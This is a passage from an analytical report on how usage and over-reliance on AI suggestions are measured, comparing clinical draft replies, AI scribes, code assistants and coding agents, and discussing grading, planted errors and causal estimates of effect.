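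In the study of 40 developers, self-reports and recordings partly agreed. Developers with higher offloading scores tended to credit the tool with more of the thinking (a correlation of 0.23) and to feel less ownership of the result (−0.37). Trust had almost no relationship with the score, but 35 of the 40 rated their trust at 4 or 5 out of 5, and with so little variation a relationship would be hard to detect.

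The wording of a question can affect what people report as much as their honesty does. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) surveyed eleven teams at a software organisation about AI that carries out actions itself. On one question, one person in ten reported unsupervised use, three said the AI needed approval, two said no and four were unsure. On another, which let people tick several options, 32 of 33 reported at least one such capability. The second question didn't separate what a tool could do from what the respondent had used it for, and it didn't cover how closely anyone supervised the tool.

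Self-reports are more useful for learning why workers act as they do than for measuring how often they do it. Some writers told Bhat and colleagues that they had stopped reading suggestions to the end, which a log of accepted suggestions would not have shown. Workers are likely to remember one recent case better than a month of them, so a support firm could pick a few replies at random each day and ask the agent, within minutes of sending, what she had checked. If she says she looked up the order, the firm can check its records to see whether she opened it.

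## What the usage figures for clinical drafts and code assistants measure

Few employers record what their workers check. Hospitals and software companies mostly publish a single percentage for how much of the AI's output people use. These percentages range from under 3% to over 90%, partly because they measure different things.

### Starting from a draft reply

Many American hospitals let patients message their doctors through a website. Some have added AI drafting to their records software, which shows a suggested reply beside the message, with one button to start from the draft and another to start from a blank page.

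In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024) followed 162 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at Stanford for five weeks in 2023. They counted a draft as used when the clinician clicked "start with draft", which the average clinician did for 20% of the replies that had a draft available. Their data also give two lower rates.

| Calculation | Rate |
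|---|---|
| Average of each clinician's own rate, counting only replies with a draft available | 20% |
| All drafts used, divided by all replies with a draft available | 14% |
| All drafts used, divided by all replies | 11% |

The first two differ because they weight clinicians differently, as in the earlier example of three support agents. Doctors and other senior practitioners in gastroenterology had an average individual rate of 24%, but together they used 9% of their drafts. Most of them answered few messages, and someone who answers two messages and starts from one draft has a rate of 50%. Ten gastroenterology nurses, who answered far more messages, accounted for almost a third of all the drafts used.

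A click doesn't show how much of the draft reached the patient. The Dutch hospital study by Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues recorded both, for 100 clinicians in 14 specialties over 16 weeks in 2024. The clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies. Of those, 227 (43%), or a quarter of all replies, passed the study's test for keeping at least 10% of the draft. The abstract describes these clinicians as using "a large part of the suggested text", which is generous for a 10% cut-off. But as described earlier, the score behind the cut-off probably missed replies that kept much of the draft. The share of replies with a substantial amount of AI text is therefore likely between 25% and 58%.

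Dutch clinicians used AI drafts for 58% of the replies that had one, and Stanford clinicians for 14%, when both rates are calculated the same way. Much of this gap may come from which departments took part, rather than from Dutch clinicians being keener on the drafts. The two hospitals tested different mixes of specialties, and within the Dutch hospital the share of replies started from a draft ranged from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics. In gastroenterology, which took part in both studies, the rates were 30% in the Netherlands and 19% at Stanford. The Dutch clinicians had also completed a compulsory online course before getting access.

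Click counts also leave out the time people spend on drafts they don't use. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (2024), Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues compared 10,679 replies by doctors in San Diego with and without access to drafts. Access raised the time between opening a message and starting a reply by about 22%. Time spent writing didn't change significantly, and replies were 18% longer. These figures cover every reply, including those that doctors began with a blank page, so doctors may have spent part of the extra reading time on drafts they then rejected.

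In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who kept at least 10% of the draft took a median of 53 seconds to start and 74 seconds to write. Those who began with a blank page took 34 seconds to start and 88 seconds to write. The difference in total time was not statistically significant.

#### The same words with different advice

Tai-Seale and colleagues print a draft that shows why the amount of text kept can also mislead. A patient had written about a prescription, a vaccine and a trip to Thailand. The AI's draft included an offer to write a new prescription for a 1.75 mg dose. The doctor kept the greeting, the congratulations on losing weight and the good wishes for the trip, but replaced the offer with a warning that the dose was fairly high and a question about side effects. The reply kept nearly three-quarters of the draft's words and counts as modified use under the definitions used here, but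 the doctor rejected the draft's main clinical proposal, the new prescription.

#### The wider pattern

In *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) found 23 studies of AI-drafted replies, all from the United States. Sixteen took place outside normal clinical work, for example with doctors rating answers to invented messages. Only three of the seven studies in working hospitals reported how often clinicians used the drafts, typically measured by clicks on "start with draft". The overall rates were 12%, 17.5% and 20%.

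The study by Afshar and colleagues that reported the 17.5% rate began with 27 physicians. In a follow-up period the researchers added 17 nurses, and use rose to 35.8%. Nurses may have found the drafts more useful, as they did in gastroenterology at Stanford, but the physicians' habits could also have changed over time. Only 2.6% of the drafts in the study were used with little or no editing.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 studies of drafted replies and reports the same pattern of low use and almost universal editing. This is weak confirmation, because the two reviews share four authors and probably many of the same studies.

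### How much of a visit note doctors change

Usage figures are much higher for visit notes. An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the patient's record. The doctor has to file a note anyway, and has usually decided to use the AI before the draft exists. Researchers therefore tend to measure how much of the draft doctors change rather than how often they choose to use it.

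Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The doctors left 14.9% of notes unedited and changed 9% of the words in the median note. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed, so the median is a poor guide to how much any one doctor edits.

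The company that sells the scribe calculated the figures with this formula:

share changed = (words added, deleted or substituted) / (words in the final note)

Taylor and colleagues describe the result as the percentage of AI-generated words that doctors changed, but the formula divides the number of words added or deleted by the length of the final text. If a doctor keeps all of a 100-word draft and adds 100 words, the result is 100/200, or 50%, even though she changed none of the AI's words. If she deletes half of a 100-word draft, the result is 50/50, or 100%, even though half the draft remains. A hospital could avoid this by separately reporting the share of the draft that doctors kept and the number of words they added.

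#### The missing notes

The more serious problem is that technical faults left the vendor with editing figures for only 960 of the 7,545 notes, or 13%. These notes were not chosen at random. Without knowing why the other figures are missing, we can say only that the unedited share of all the notes was between 2%, if doctors edited every note without a figure, and 89%, if they edited none of them. With a random sample of 960, the margin of error around the 14.9% unedited share would be only about two percentage points.

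Neither extreme is plausible, but the measured notes do seem unusual. Doctors in family and internal medicine made up 74% of the participants but supplied 97% of these notes. Dermatology, endocrinology, and obstetrics and gynaecology supplied none. Ear, nose and throat doctors supplied 21 and changed a median of 34%, while paediatricians supplied four and changed 22%. They edited all 25. If a quarter of all 7,545 notes came from specialties like these, the true share of unedited notes would be closer to 11% than 15%, and the median change would probably be above 9%.

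The error could also go the other way. Doctors used the scribe for between 10 and 809 notes each, so one or two busy doctors could supply most of a sample of 960. If those doctors edited heavily, the published median would be too high. The doctors' averages came separately from the vendor and may cover more than the 960 notes, so the range and the median may not describe the same notes. A hospital with this problem should at least compare the measured and missing notes by doctor, specialty and date before publishing a figure.

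#### What the edits change

A change of 9% could mean tidier prose or a different treatment. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at another Californian hospital. They divided the changes into 713 passages and gave each one or more labels. Of these passages, 40% involved orders for tests and procedures, 30% symptoms, 27% medication and 26% diagnoses. Only 7% involved tone or degree of certainty.

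In one example from Guo and colleagues, the draft gave the dose of an epilepsy drug as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician corrected it to 500 mg. In a 300-word note, that edit would count as a change of about 1%, so a clinician who changes very little may still have checked the draft carefully. However, Guo and colleagues sampled only notes that clinicians had edited, so their results don't show whether anyone checked the unedited notes. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, since the eight coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.57).

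### What programmers accepted in 2022

Code assistants came into wide use before clinical drafts did, and their logs are more detailed. The early version of GitHub Copilot showed a suggestion in grey text ahead of the cursor when a programmer paused. Pressing a key accepted the suggestion, and typing anything else rejected it. Programmers who kept typing without looking at the suggestion therefore count as having rejected it, although it was unseen by the definitions used here.

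The acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. A stricter measure compares the accepted text with the code some minutes later. If a programmer accepts 60 characters and deletes 15, 75% of the characters are retained. The suggestion is no longer "unchanged", but it still counts as "mostly unchanged" under the looser 33% rule that Ziegler and colleagues used. Their averages over four weeks in early 2022, per 100 suggestions Copilot showed, were as follows:

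| Stage | Suggestions remaining |
|---|---|
| Shown | 100 |
| Accepted | 27 |
| Unchanged after 30 seconds | 18 |
| Unchanged after 10 minutes | 13 |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 20 |

A company could truthfully report that programmers used 27%, 20% or 13% of what Copilot offered.

Ziegler and colleagues also asked the programmers how productive they felt. The answers had a correlation of 0.24 with the acceptance rate but none with the share of accepted suggestions still unchanged after ten minutes. Their explanation is that a suggestion can help as a template even if the programmer then rewrites it. That is reasonable, but people can misjudge their own productivity, so the result doesn't establish that acceptance is the better measure of value. The acceptance rate is also easy to inflate. As they point out, cutting each suggestion in half and showing the halves one after the other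 would probably turn one acceptance into two without helping the programmer any more.

#### Accepting first and checking later

Some programmers accept code before deciding whether they want it, which is one reason accepted code changes so quickly. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers work on short tasks with Copilot. Immediately afterwards, they watched recordings of their own sessions and labelled each step with one of 12 activities. One was "deferring thought", which meant accepting a suggestion without fully checking it, but planning to check it later.

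The programmers accepted roughly 350 suggestions, and 61 times they chose the label for accepting one before checking it. Some did this because accepted code appeared in colour, which was easier to read than the grey text of a suggestion. Others received a function one line at a time and couldn't judge the first line until they had seen the rest. The programmers later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they had checked first.

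Because of this behaviour, the acceptance rate overstates how many suggestions programmers wanted to keep. Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting the accepted suggestions that survive for some period, such as ten minutes. The behaviour also makes decision time harder to interpret. Programmers spent an average of 3 seconds on the deferred suggestions before accepting them, but 15 seconds when the researchers included checking afterwards, so timing only the period before acceptance would make these programmers look far more careless than they were.

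Programmers with more than six years of professional experience accepted 30% of suggestions, and the others accepted 38%. Each group had about ten people, and acceptance rates varied widely within both, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Mozannar and colleagues draw no conclusion from it.

Clicking "start with draft" likewise opens the text for editing without committing the clinician to using it, and the Dutch system didn't let clinicians send a draft straight to the patient. The 58% figure is therefore closer to a programmer's acceptance rate than to a measure of how often the draft's text ended up in the reply.

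### Code written by agents

These 2022 figures describe a tool that completed the code a programmer was typing. Programmers now often give a whole task to an AI agent, which reads the project, edits several files and runs tests. The programmer then decides what to include in a commit (a saved set of changes), rather than accepting or rejecting each line as it appears. A team may then decide whether to merge a pull request (a proposed set of changes) into the shared code.

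#### What developers commit

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had agreed to record their work with agents. Developers committed 59.4% of the code that the agents wrote, or 65.4% if code that an agent wrote and then replaced itself is left out. The first figure suits a company that pays for everything the agent produces, while the second is closer to measuring how much of the agent's finished work people kept. Both exclude the quarter of sessions in which developers committed only their own code, so anything the agents wrote in those sessions doesn't lower either figure.

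Developers committed 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where they left almost all the writing to it, compared with 55.9% in sessions where both wrote part of the result. Baumann and colleagues caution that the agents may have done better work in the first group, or the developers may have checked it less closely. An automatic scanner found that code from the first group introduced about 3.2 times as many security flaws per line as jointly written code, which is a reason to take the second explanation seriously. But the two groups may also have involved different kinds of software.

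The share of agent-written code that gets committed doesn't show how much developers corrected the agent first. Developers objected to or interrupted the agent's work in about half of their conversation turns. If a developer rejects two attempts and the agent rewrites the code each time, the final version still counts as agent code committed in full. The developers in the sample were also early adopters willing to publish their sessions, and they may supervise agents differently from other programmers.

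#### What happens after merging

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed code after it entered the shared project. Their counts also give a rough acceptance rate for whole changes. In the 256 projects that met their criteria, agents had opened 4,563 pull requests and people 3,132. Teams merged 50% of the agents' requests and 76% of the people's. Some of the agents' requests were newer and may still have been awaiting a decision, so the true gap could be smaller.

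The researchers then tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests until the end of 2025, at least five months after each merge. They separated Devin, which is sold as an autonomous software engineer, from four assistants that a developer directs more closely (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code). The table gives the share of lines that somebody later modified, weighting every pull request equally.

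| Unit | Written by people | Supervised assistants | Devin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 34.5% | 24.1% | 38.0% |
| Block of adjacent lines | 44.8% | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| File | 88.2% | 81.3% | 91.5% |

About three-quarters of the supervised assistants' code survived when measured by lines, but less than a fifth did when measured by files, because one edit anywhere in a file counts as a modification. Weighting every line equally lowers Devin's modification rate from 38.0% to 23.6%, because a single enormous pull request supplied 42% of its lines and large requests were modified less.

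The researchers compared code within the same projects using a hazard ratio, which compares the chance that two kinds of code will be modified at any given moment after merging. The ratio for the supervised assistants was 0.76, so their lines were about a quarter less likely to be modified than people's. Devin's ratio was 0.95, too close to 1 to show a difference. When the researchers weighted every line equally, the difference for the supervised assistants was no longer statistically significant.

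Other studies disagree about whether agents' code lasts longer than people's, about as long, or less long. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested whether differences in method could explain the disagreement by running 88 versions of the analysis on one set of data. They varied, for example, how to follow a line that moves, whether a formatting change counts as a modification, and whether to compare code across projects or only within them. For the supervised assistants, these choices changed the size of the difference but almost never its direction. For Devin, when the calculation treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 versions that compared code across projects found that its lines were modified sooner than people's. Only 3 of the 22 found this when the calculation accounted for one commit often changing many lines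 in the same project.

Long survival is also poor evidence that anyone approved of the code. A line may last because it works well, or because nobody has needed to look at that part of the program. Survival studies also miss corrections that a developer makes before merging an agent's work, and they count the corrected lines as the agent's. When the researchers inspected 325 merged requests attributed to agents, they found that people had made some of the substantial changes in 22% and all of them in 6%.

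### Comparing figures across the two fields

Two figures can be compared only if they count the same kind of event at the same stage of the work. The main figures in this section cover three stages.

| Stage | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| The worker opens or accepts the suggestion | 14% of available drafts at Stanford; 58% of replies in the Dutch hospital | 27% of Copilot suggestions shown |
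| The worker finishes and hands over the result | A median of 9% of words changed in visit notes | 59% of agents' code committed |
| Others have had months to change it | No equivalent for a reply already sent | 76% of supervised assistants' merged lines unmodified |

The figures in the first row all count a choice made before editing, but they don't show whether doctors or programmers are more willing to follow AI, because the choices differ. Copilot showed about 22 suggestions per hour of work, and the accepted ones averaged 53 characters. A doctor gets one complete letter per message and has to press one of two buttons.

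In the second row, both figures describe how much AI text remained when the worker finished. But a one-word correction counts as one changed word in a note and can count as a whole changed line in code. The note figure is also a median across documents, whereas the code figure gives more weight to long sessions.

Usage figures can be close by coincidence even when they measure different things. Dutch clinicians kept at least 10% of the draft in 43% of the replies they started from a draft, and 46% of accepted Copilot suggestions were unchanged after ten minutes. A reply counts toward the first figure even if the clinician discarded most of the draft, but a suggestion counts toward the second only if the programmer didn't change a single character.

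The most similarly defined figures are the shares of all suggestions that people kept with little or no change. These were 2.6% for the drafted replies in the study by Afshar and colleagues, and 13% to 20% for Copilot, depending on how much change is allowed. Differences in length alone could produce a large gap. If a worker has a 1% chance of changing any given word, a ten-word suggestion stays unchanged 90% of the time and a 100-word reply only 37% of the time. A fair comparison would need suggestions of similar length and the same measure of editing, taken when the worker sends the reply or commits the code.

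## Judging whether following a suggestion was right

Usage figures show how many suggestions a worker used, but not how good the suggestions were. To judge the worker's choices, a researcher also has to grade the suggestions.

### The four outcomes

A suggestion can be right or wrong, and the worker can follow it or reject it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, use these names for the four combinations:

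| | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Worker followed it | Correct adherence | Detrimental adherence (over-reliance) |
| Worker rejected it | Detrimental overriding (under-reliance) | Corrective overriding |

Suppose two support agents, Dana and Eli, each see 100 drafts, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Each follows 40.

| | Dana | Eli |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts followed | 40 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
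| Wrong drafts followed | 0 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Adherence rate (share of all drafts followed) | 40% | 40% |
| Over-reliance (share of wrong drafts followed) | 0% | 40% |
| Under-reliance (share of right drafts rejected) | 50% | 60% |
| Share of right drafts followed, minus share of wrong drafts followed | 50 points | 0 points |

The last row measures how well each agent tells right drafts from wrong ones. Eli follows 40% of the right drafts and 40% of the wrong ones, so he would do just as well choosing at random.

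As with adherence, the result depends on the denominator. Eli followed 40% of the wrong drafts (8 of 20), but only 20% of the drafts he followed were wrong (8 of 40). The second figure depends on how often the assistant is wrong as well as on Eli. If a new version got 95 of 100 drafts right and he still followed 40% of both the right and the wrong ones, only 5% of the drafts he followed would be wrong, even though he'd be no more careful than before.

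Better results don't prove better judgement either. Suppose Eli's own replies are right 60% of the time and the drafts are right 80% of the time. If he follows 40% of drafts at random, 68% of his replies will be right. If he follows 80% at random, 76% will be. Mishra and colleagues found that people can start following more advice without becoming more selective. They had 240 people judge used-car prices with AI advice based on photographs and technical specifications. Some could see what the AI had concluded from each source. When the two conclusions agreed, these people followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen cases in which the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the two conclusions agreed.

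Dana's under-reliance may not have hurt customers. She rejected 40 right drafts, but her own replies may have been just as good. To find out, a researcher has to grade the replies she sent instead.

### Grading edits

The four outcomes allow only for following a suggestion fully or not at all, but an edit can change whether a draft is right.

| What the edit did | Draft | Reply the agent sent | How to count it |
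|---|---|---|---|
| Removed an error | "Your refund will take 5 days." | "Your refund will take 10 days." | A caught error |
| Left an error in place | "Your refund will take 5 days." | "Your $40 refund will take 5 days." | Over-reliance |
| Added an error | "Your refund will take 10 days." | "Your refund will take 7 days." | Under-reliance, since the draft was better |
| Changed only the tone | "Your refund will take 10 days." | "So sorry! Your refund will take 10 days." | The same as verbatim use |

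A tone-only edit to a wrong draft is over-reliance, even though the log shows that the agent worked on the text.

To sort edits this way, a researcher has to grade the draft and the reply against the same list of facts. Suppose an agent edits 30 drafts, 10 of which contain an error. She removes six of the errors, leaves four, and adds an error to three drafts that were right. Seven of the replies are then wrong, compared with 10 of the drafts. If she had changed only the greetings, her rate of modified use would be the same, but all 10 errors would have reached customers. In a long document such as a visit note, it is better to grade each statement separately, because a single label for the whole note can't show how much one wrong dose among 20 correct statements matters.

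### Deciding what was right

The picture-labelling task in Almog's study had an answer key, but most replies, notes and reports don't. Researchers can ask experts to grade them, wait for the outcome, or plant errors in the suggestions.

#### Blind expert grading

In blind grading, qualified people score the work without knowing who used AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) used this method with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to do a similar task with no AI, with the language model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in how to prompt it.

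About half the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe by answering 18 questions, a task that suited GPT-4. The others advised a fictional company on which of its three brands to invest in. The spreadsheet for this task looked complete, but details in some interview notes pointed to a different answer. The researchers designed this second task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong unless the consultant guided it.

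The brand task had one right answer, so graders could mark each recommendation as correct or not. Graders who didn't know the right answer also scored how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. The final version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, published in 2026, reports average scores of 5.9 out of 10 for consultants without AI, 6.9 for those with GPT-4, and 7.3 for those with both GPT-4 and the training. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with AI scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without.

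Blind graders can reward a well-argued mistake. If a firm asks experts only whether a reply was good, it could count some over-reliance on the AI as sound judgement. The graders need the facts of the case, such as the customer's order or the patient's record, as well as the text.

The measured gain from AI also depends on what graders look for. On the shoe task, business students scored the answers of consultants with AI 30% to 34% higher than those of consultants without it. Design students with footwear experience rated only the creativity of each shoe idea and put the gain at 12% to 14%. When three of these design students graded all 18 questions, the gain rose to between 36% and 39%.

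Expert grading is slow and expensive. The experts also read real messages that customers or patients wrote to someone else, so a firm has to remove identifying details and have a legal basis for sharing the rest.

#### Later outcomes

A firm can judge whether following a suggestion was right by the outcome, such as whether the customer wrote back with the same problem or whether the code failed. This avoids relying on a grader's taste, but outcomes also depend on luck and other events. For example, a bad reply can look good because the customer gave up instead of complaining.

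Researchers also see outcomes only for the reply the worker sent. If a support agent rejects a draft and the customer is happy, nobody learns whether the draft would have worked just as well. And a hospital that notices a dangerous reply has to correct it at once, even though researchers then can't observe what the reply would have led to.

#### Planted errors

Researchers who plant errors in suggestions know which suggestions are wrong. The main weakness of this method is that the errors can change the behaviour under study. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 people an AI that drew diagrams with errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. An experiment with many planted errors may therefore underestimate how often people follow the rare mistakes of a good assistant. Planted errors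 may also be easier or harder to notice than the assistant's own.

In live work, a planted error could reach a customer or patient. It is safer to plant errors in practice cases, or to use software that stops the reply from being sent. Workers should know beforehand that some suggestions may contain planted errors. At Alibaba, Ni and colleagues compared consistent with inconsistent suggestions, which doesn't require planting errors.

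### Planted errors in cover letters

In the cover-letter experiment mentioned earlier, the assistant showed up to five possible continuations when a writer asked for help. Rismani and colleagues had a language model add one spelling or grammar mistake each to two of every five suggestions.

Half of the 48 writers first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked. The researchers wanted to know how people's understanding of a system (their mental model) affects how they supervise it. They expected writers who had seen the explanation to accept fewer mistakes.

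| | Video on how to use it | Video that also explained how it works | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted, per request for help | 65% | 69% | 0.253 |
| Share of accepted suggestions with a planted error | 14.6% | 22.6% | 0.084 |
| Planted errors accepted per 1,000 words | 6 | 11 | 0.015 |

The results indicated the opposite. Writers who had seen the explanation accepted suggestions about as often as the others, but accepted more errors. Grammarly, an automatic grammar checker, also recommended more corrections to their finished letters. The researchers' ratings of the letters for relevance, flow and tone showed no clear difference.

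Errors appeared in 40% of the suggestions, and both groups did much better than chance at avoiding them. If every request had shown five suggestions, the writers who saw the shorter video would have accepted roughly 19% of the correct suggestions and 5% of the faulty ones. The other group would have accepted 18% and 8%. The gap between the two acceptance rates is therefore about 14 percentage points for the first group and 10 for the second.

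Rismani and colleagues counted an error as soon as the writer accepted the suggestion, even if the writer then fixed it. One participant remembered accepting a suggestion once or twice and then removing the mistake, which this method counts the same as leaving it in the letter. The Grammarly check covers the finished letters, but it also picks up mistakes the writers made themselves. Tracing each planted error through the log to check whether it was still in the final letter would be a better measure.

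In the group that saw the explanation, 42% were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. When the researchers took native language into account, the difference in errors per word was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.073). Their eight-person pilot study had found the opposite pattern, with errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who had seen the explanation and 22% of those accepted by the others. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that explaining an assistant makes people less careful. Because the planted errors were in spelling and grammar, it also can't show whether writers would have noticed a false claim about their own qualifications.

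### Whether keeping GPT-4's text improved the work

Dell'Acqua and colleagues also measured how much of GPT-4's text the consultants kept. In their 2023 working paper, they compared each answer on the shoe task with every response GPT-4 had given that consultant, and used the closest match:

retention = 1 − d(a, r*) / max(length of a, length of r*)

Here a is the consultant's answer, r* is the closest response, and d is the edit distance between them in characters, counting a swap of two neighbouring characters as one change. The measure captures edit similarity, not the share of text retained, despite its name. It therefore falls when a consultant adds her own text to a pasted response or combines two responses.

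Most consultants kept nearly everything. The most common average was about 0.87, and those who kept more tended to get higher scores. The fitted line was

score = 7.55 + 1.21 × retention

so a consultant with a retention of 0.9 would score about half a point more, out of 10, than one with 0.5.

In Fortune (2023), members of the team described this as cause and effect, writing that consultants' changes "actually degraded" the quality of GPT-4's output. The correlation doesn't establish that editing lowered quality, because people edit bad drafts more than good ones. Suppose a consultant gets one response worth 8 out of 10 and submits it unchanged, then gets another worth 5 and improves it to 6. Her unedited answer scores higher than her edited one, even though her edit improved the work.

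In their working paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a consultant might keep an AI's whole response because she had stopped thinking, or because she had used several prompts to improve it. Consultants who received training kept more of the AI's text and scored higher, which fits either explanation.

The correlation may also partly reflect a tendency by GPT-4 to score its own writing highly. The scores in this analysis almost certainly came from GPT-4, though the working paper doesn't identify the grader. A fitted line passes through the average, so the average score must have been at least 7.55. Human graders gave consultants with AI an average of only 5.7 to 5.8, while GPT-4, which graded the same answers as a check, gave them about 8.5.

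The experiment's logs could provide a better test. Human graders could score each original response and the consultant's edited version without knowing which was which. The difference between the two scores would show whether the editing helped.

#### The task GPT-4 did badly

Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that consultants who did badly with AI "tended to blindly adopt its output", and refer to the retention measure. But in the working paper they calculate retention only for the shoe task, so they report no correlation between copying and mistakes on the brand task.

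On the brand task, 84% of consultants chose the right brand without AI, compared with 71% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and training. Because consultants were randomly assigned to these groups, the net drops of 13 and 24 percentage points are strong evidence that access to GPT-4 led some of them to the wrong answer. Others who chose wrong with GPT-4 may not have been following it, since 16% chose wrong without it.

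Measuring retained text might not have revealed how this happened. A consultant could take GPT-4's choice of brand and write the memo herself, which would be over-reliance with almost no retained text. Another could choose the brand himself and have GPT-4 write the memo, as one consultant in the study did. His retention would be high even though the recommendation was his own. Consultants with AI also spent 18% to 30% less time on the task, so some may have missed the details in the interview notes. Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing the brand GPT-4 recommended to each consultant with the brand the consultant chose.

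#### Stronger and weaker consultants

Dell'Acqua and colleagues divided consultants into halves by their scores on the first task, which everyone did without AI. On the shoe task, the weaker half scored 43% higher with GPT-4 than they had on the first task, and the stronger half scored 17% higher. Some of this difference would have appeared without AI, because people who score badly once, partly through bad luck, tend to do better the next time. Comparing each half with consultants of similar skill who had no AI would remove this effect.

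The working paper doesn't report retention separately for the stronger and weaker halves of the consultants, so it doesn't show whether the weaker half copied more. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that when inexperienced people gain most from AI on simple tasks, they may just be pasting in its output. But pasting may be the right decision on a task that GPT-4 does well. The weaker half were also hardly novices, since the firm hires only about 1% of applicants.

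### When checking costs more than the error

One objection to counting over-reliance is that following a wrong suggestion can be reasonable. Checking takes time, and if most drafts are right and mistakes are easy to fix, a sensible worker will let some mistakes through. Rismani and colleagues similarly suggest that their writers' lack of checking may have been "a reasonable adaptation" to the task.

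The argument can be made precise. Let p be the chance that a draft is wrong, q the chance that a check catches the error, L the cost of an error that gets through, and c the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

p × q × L > c

Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong and each error takes ten minutes to fix later. An expert can check a draft quickly, while a novice has to look up the rules and still misses most errors.

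| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| Time to check a draft | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 30% |
| Average time saved by a check | 54 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Worth checking? | Yes | No |

If an expert and a novice both follow every draft without checking it, each has an over-reliance rate of 100%. But only the expert is making a mistake by not checking. The novice would lose time by checking, and the firm might do better to have someone else look at the drafts. A high over-reliance rate shows that errors are getting through, but not that the worker is careless.

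Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error would do and who would bear it. If an error means a dangerous dose of medicine, L is so large that even a slow and unreliable check is worthwhile. An agent with three customers waiting saves 30 seconds by skipping the check, but the customer loses ten minutes if the suggestion is wrong, so what is reasonable for her may be bad for the customer and the firm. In the cover-letter experiment, the company was fictional and the writers had at most 20 minutes, so mistakes did them very little harm. People applying for real jobs would have more reason to check.

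The objection also assumes that workers know roughly how often the assistant is wrong. But Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that the limits of GPT-4's abilities are not always obvious, even to experienced professionals doing familiar work. A worker who has underestimated p may skip a check that would have been worth the time. To distinguish this mistake from a sensible decision not to check, researchers can ask workers how often they think the drafts are wrong and compare their answers with the error rate in the graded sample.

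## Estimating what following suggestions does to performance

Grading shows whether a worker was right to follow a particular draft. A firm also wants to know how much following drafts raises or lowers performance overall, which requires estimating what the results would have been if workers hadn't followed them.

### Why comparing frequent and infrequent followers misleads

Comparing chats in which agents followed the draft with chats in which they didn't can overstate the benefit of following, because agents choose when to follow. An assistant tends to write better drafts for easy cases, so agents follow those drafts more often, and easy cases usually end well with or without help.

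Suppose the drafts don't affect whether a customer's problem gets solved, and agents solve 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones whether they copy, edit or ignore the draft.

| | Easy chats | Hard chats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Solved when the agent followed the draft | 54 of 60 | 10 of 20 | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Solved when the agent didn't follow it | 36 of 40 | 40 of 80 | 76 of 120 (63%) |

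Following a useless draft appears to raise the success rate by 17 percentage points.

Comparing workers with each other can mislead in the opposite direction. At Alibaba, Ni and colleagues found that agents with lower earlier ratings and less time in the job followed suggestions more often. Frequent followers would therefore have had lower ratings even without the assistant. Comparing chats handled by the same agent removes this difference, but agents still choose when to follow suggestions. Alibaba's agents followed more suggestions when a customer first made contact, and fewer when they were handling more chats at once. Researchers can adjust for anything recorded in the log, but not for what only the agent noticed, such as a customer losing patience.

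### The effect of access and the effect of use

Randomising access solves part of this problem. If a firm gives the assistant to a random half of its agents, the difference in average results between the halves is the effect of access. A manager can use this to decide whether to buy the tool.

The effect of use is the effect of following suggestions, among those whom access led to follow them. Researchers estimate it with a ratio:

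effect of use = (average result with access − average result without) / (use rate with access − use rate without)

Suppose access raises customer ratings by 0.04 points on a five-point scale, and raises the share of chats in which agents follow a suggestion from 0 to 0.20. The estimated effect of full use is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20 points. In 100 chats, access adds 4 rating points in total. If it changed nothing in the 80 chats where agents didn't follow a suggestion, all 4 points must come from the other 20, or 0.20 each. (Alibaba's estimates, 0.042 for access and 0.184 for full use, are close to these invented ones.)

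"Full use" is a misleading name, because the 0.20 comes from chats where agents chose to follow the suggestion. They probably picked the better suggestions, so a firm that made them follow every one shouldn't expect 0.20 points in every chat. The ratio also gives no information about agents who never follow suggestions.

### What the ratio assumes

The ratio depends on several assumptions:

- The firm assigned access at random.
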